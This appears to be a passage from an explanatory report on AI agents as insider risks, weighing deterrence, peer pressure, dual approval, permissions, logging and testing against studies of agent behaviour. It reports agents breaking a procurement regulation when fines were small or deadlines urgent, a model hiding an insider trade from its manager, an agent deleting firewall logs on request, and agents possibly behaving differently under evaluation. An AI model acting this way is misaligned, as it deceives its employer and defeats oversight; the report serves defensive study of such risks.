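Some models do respond to penalties, but telling them about a fine that is unlikely to be imposed can make them obey a rule less often. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, but only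 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

The fine equals the saving, so the company gains on average by breaking the rule unless an audit is certain. With a 20% chance of an audit, it would save $2,400 and lose an average of $480 in fines. Because the company would pay the fine, the experiment shows how the model weighed its employer's money and gives no evidence about fear. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini went back to obeying every time. Other models, including one from OpenAI, followed the command whatever the fine.

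Deterrence still works on the people who might corrupt an AI agent. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading hostile states and criminals that the organisation would detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate an agent.

### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Employees care what their colleagues think, and many hesitate to break a rule in front of others. Agents also respond to signals from the people around them, but those signals often make them less likely to comply. In the purchasing experiment, a manager's general permission to choose any supplier cut compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. An urgent deadline had a worse effect, reducing compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models when the fine was small and the regulation was stated as plain information.

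Reading that another company had been fined also raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rate from 8% to 92%. A neutral request to double-check the answer led many agents to correct a forbidden choice, while most of those that had chosen correctly kept their answer. A colleague's question can therefore prompt an agent to correct itself, much as it can with a deceived employee.

These agents tended to do whatever the boss seemed to want. This makes management override easier, because an executive who would have to persuade a reluctant clerk may only need to tell an agent that the matter is urgent. However, Okamoto and colleagues mostly tested models that companies can download and run cheaply, and the results varied so much between models that they are a poor guide to how any other model would behave.

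Ignored warnings may discourage agents less than they discourage employees. The agents in the simulated town kept reporting crimes even when their reports achieved nothing.

### When both approvers are the same model

Separation of duties protects much less if one copy of a model writes a software change and another copy approves it. The copies share whatever faults their training produced, so this is an extreme case of common-cause failure.

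In Nevo's illustration, fifty independent employees, each 98% trustworthy, have about a 36% chance of no leak. If fifty copies of one model do the work instead, and the 2% doubt is about the model itself, there is a 98% chance that no copy leaks and a 2% chance that all fifty do. The copies are therefore safer against theft, where one leak is enough, but much worse for approvals. Two copies would both be untrustworthy 2% of the time, compared with 0.04% for two independent employees. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, because they work on different tasks and read different documents.

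Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check each other. This helps, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

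Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and writing. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them. Using another developer's model for one of the two reviews raised the figure to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so part of the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer. The planted errors were also ordinary faults that nobody was trying to defend. A reviewing model from another developer is worth having, but for the most sensitive approvals at least one of the two reviewers should be a person who checks the original evidence, not the agent's summary of it.

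### Permissions and records

A limit on access works on an agent as it does on an engineer, since neither can copy a file it cannot open. The limit may be easier to impose on an agent. Researchers complain about compartments and leave for competitors, but an organisation can give an agent a login that covers one folder and expires after ten minutes. An agent also cannot carry a disk out of the building, though it could ask a person to do so.

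Agents are most useful when they can read a great deal, but that access also helps them find weak controls. The accounts clerk needed years to learn that nobody opened her monthly report. An agent with access to the finance department's email and file records could find that out in minutes. However, a company can start each task with a fresh copy of the agent that has no notes from the last one, while it can't make the clerk forget what she learned.

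In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies, including CISA and the NSA, advised organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In their example, an agent that installs updates can write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent's permissions have given the employee a power the company never meant to grant, even though the agent has no bad intentions. Parts of the US government already use agents for more than this advice allows, since military staff can build agents that work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data.

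Keeping records also works well for AI agents, as long as each agent has its own identity. An agent does all its work on computers, so a company can in principle record everything it does. That is impossible with an employee, who can also act at home or on a personal phone. But if ten agents share a login, or an agent uses an employee's, the log can't show which of them deleted a file.

Somebody still has to use the records. In the simulated town, signing every action did not reduce crime by itself. If 500 agents each take 2,000 actions a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the company gets 1,000 false alarms a day. An agent's own explanation can help sort these alarms. When the purchasing assistants broke the rule, 96% of their answers mentioned the rule, so a reader could have spotted the conflict. But Martin and Mercer warn against treating a model's explanation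 as a literal account of how it reached a decision. The models that obeyed most often were also not always the most open about their violations.

### Testing an agent thousands of times

Testing improves more than any other control. An employee would notice receiving the same suspicious request 25 times, but Okamoto and colleagues could give each model every request 25 times, changing one sentence of the instructions to see what difference it made. They found that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% between models, and that neither standard test scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance. A company therefore learns more by testing an agent in its intended job than by reading its model card.

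If human reviewers catch all 50 false requests in a test, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that their error rate is below about 6%. A company can test an agent with 3,000 false requests, and if the agent catches them all, that limit falls to 0.1%. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a month could still get up to 100 of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Thousands of tests can also miss behaviour that depends on a rare condition, as in Tipton's lottery software. The results apply only to the version tested, so an update to the agent makes the earlier 3,000 tests much less informative.

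### Does an insider need intent?

Some people object to calling an AI agent an insider because the word suggests someone who has decided to betray an employer, and current systems may be incapable of that. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, take the objection seriously. They give the example of a model that traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. They note that its instructions mentioned management's disapproval of insider trading, but that this did not affect how the model pursued its stated goal of making money. On this reading, the model did not decide to deceive anyone.

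The official definitions of insider threat don't require intent, and controls have to work whether or not the insider means harm. If an AI agent deletes a company's safety records, the company loses them whether the agent had a hidden goal, misread an instruction or followed a command that an outsider had planted in a document.

The cause still matters for the repair. Clearer wording may fix a misread instruction, while a fault from training may require a different model. The cause also affects what the controls must withstand. A simple error ends when a control blocks it, but an agent told to get a program running can look for a way around a permission that blocks it, without any malice. A company should therefore test its controls against an agent that keeps trying after the first refusal, even if nobody believes the agent means harm.
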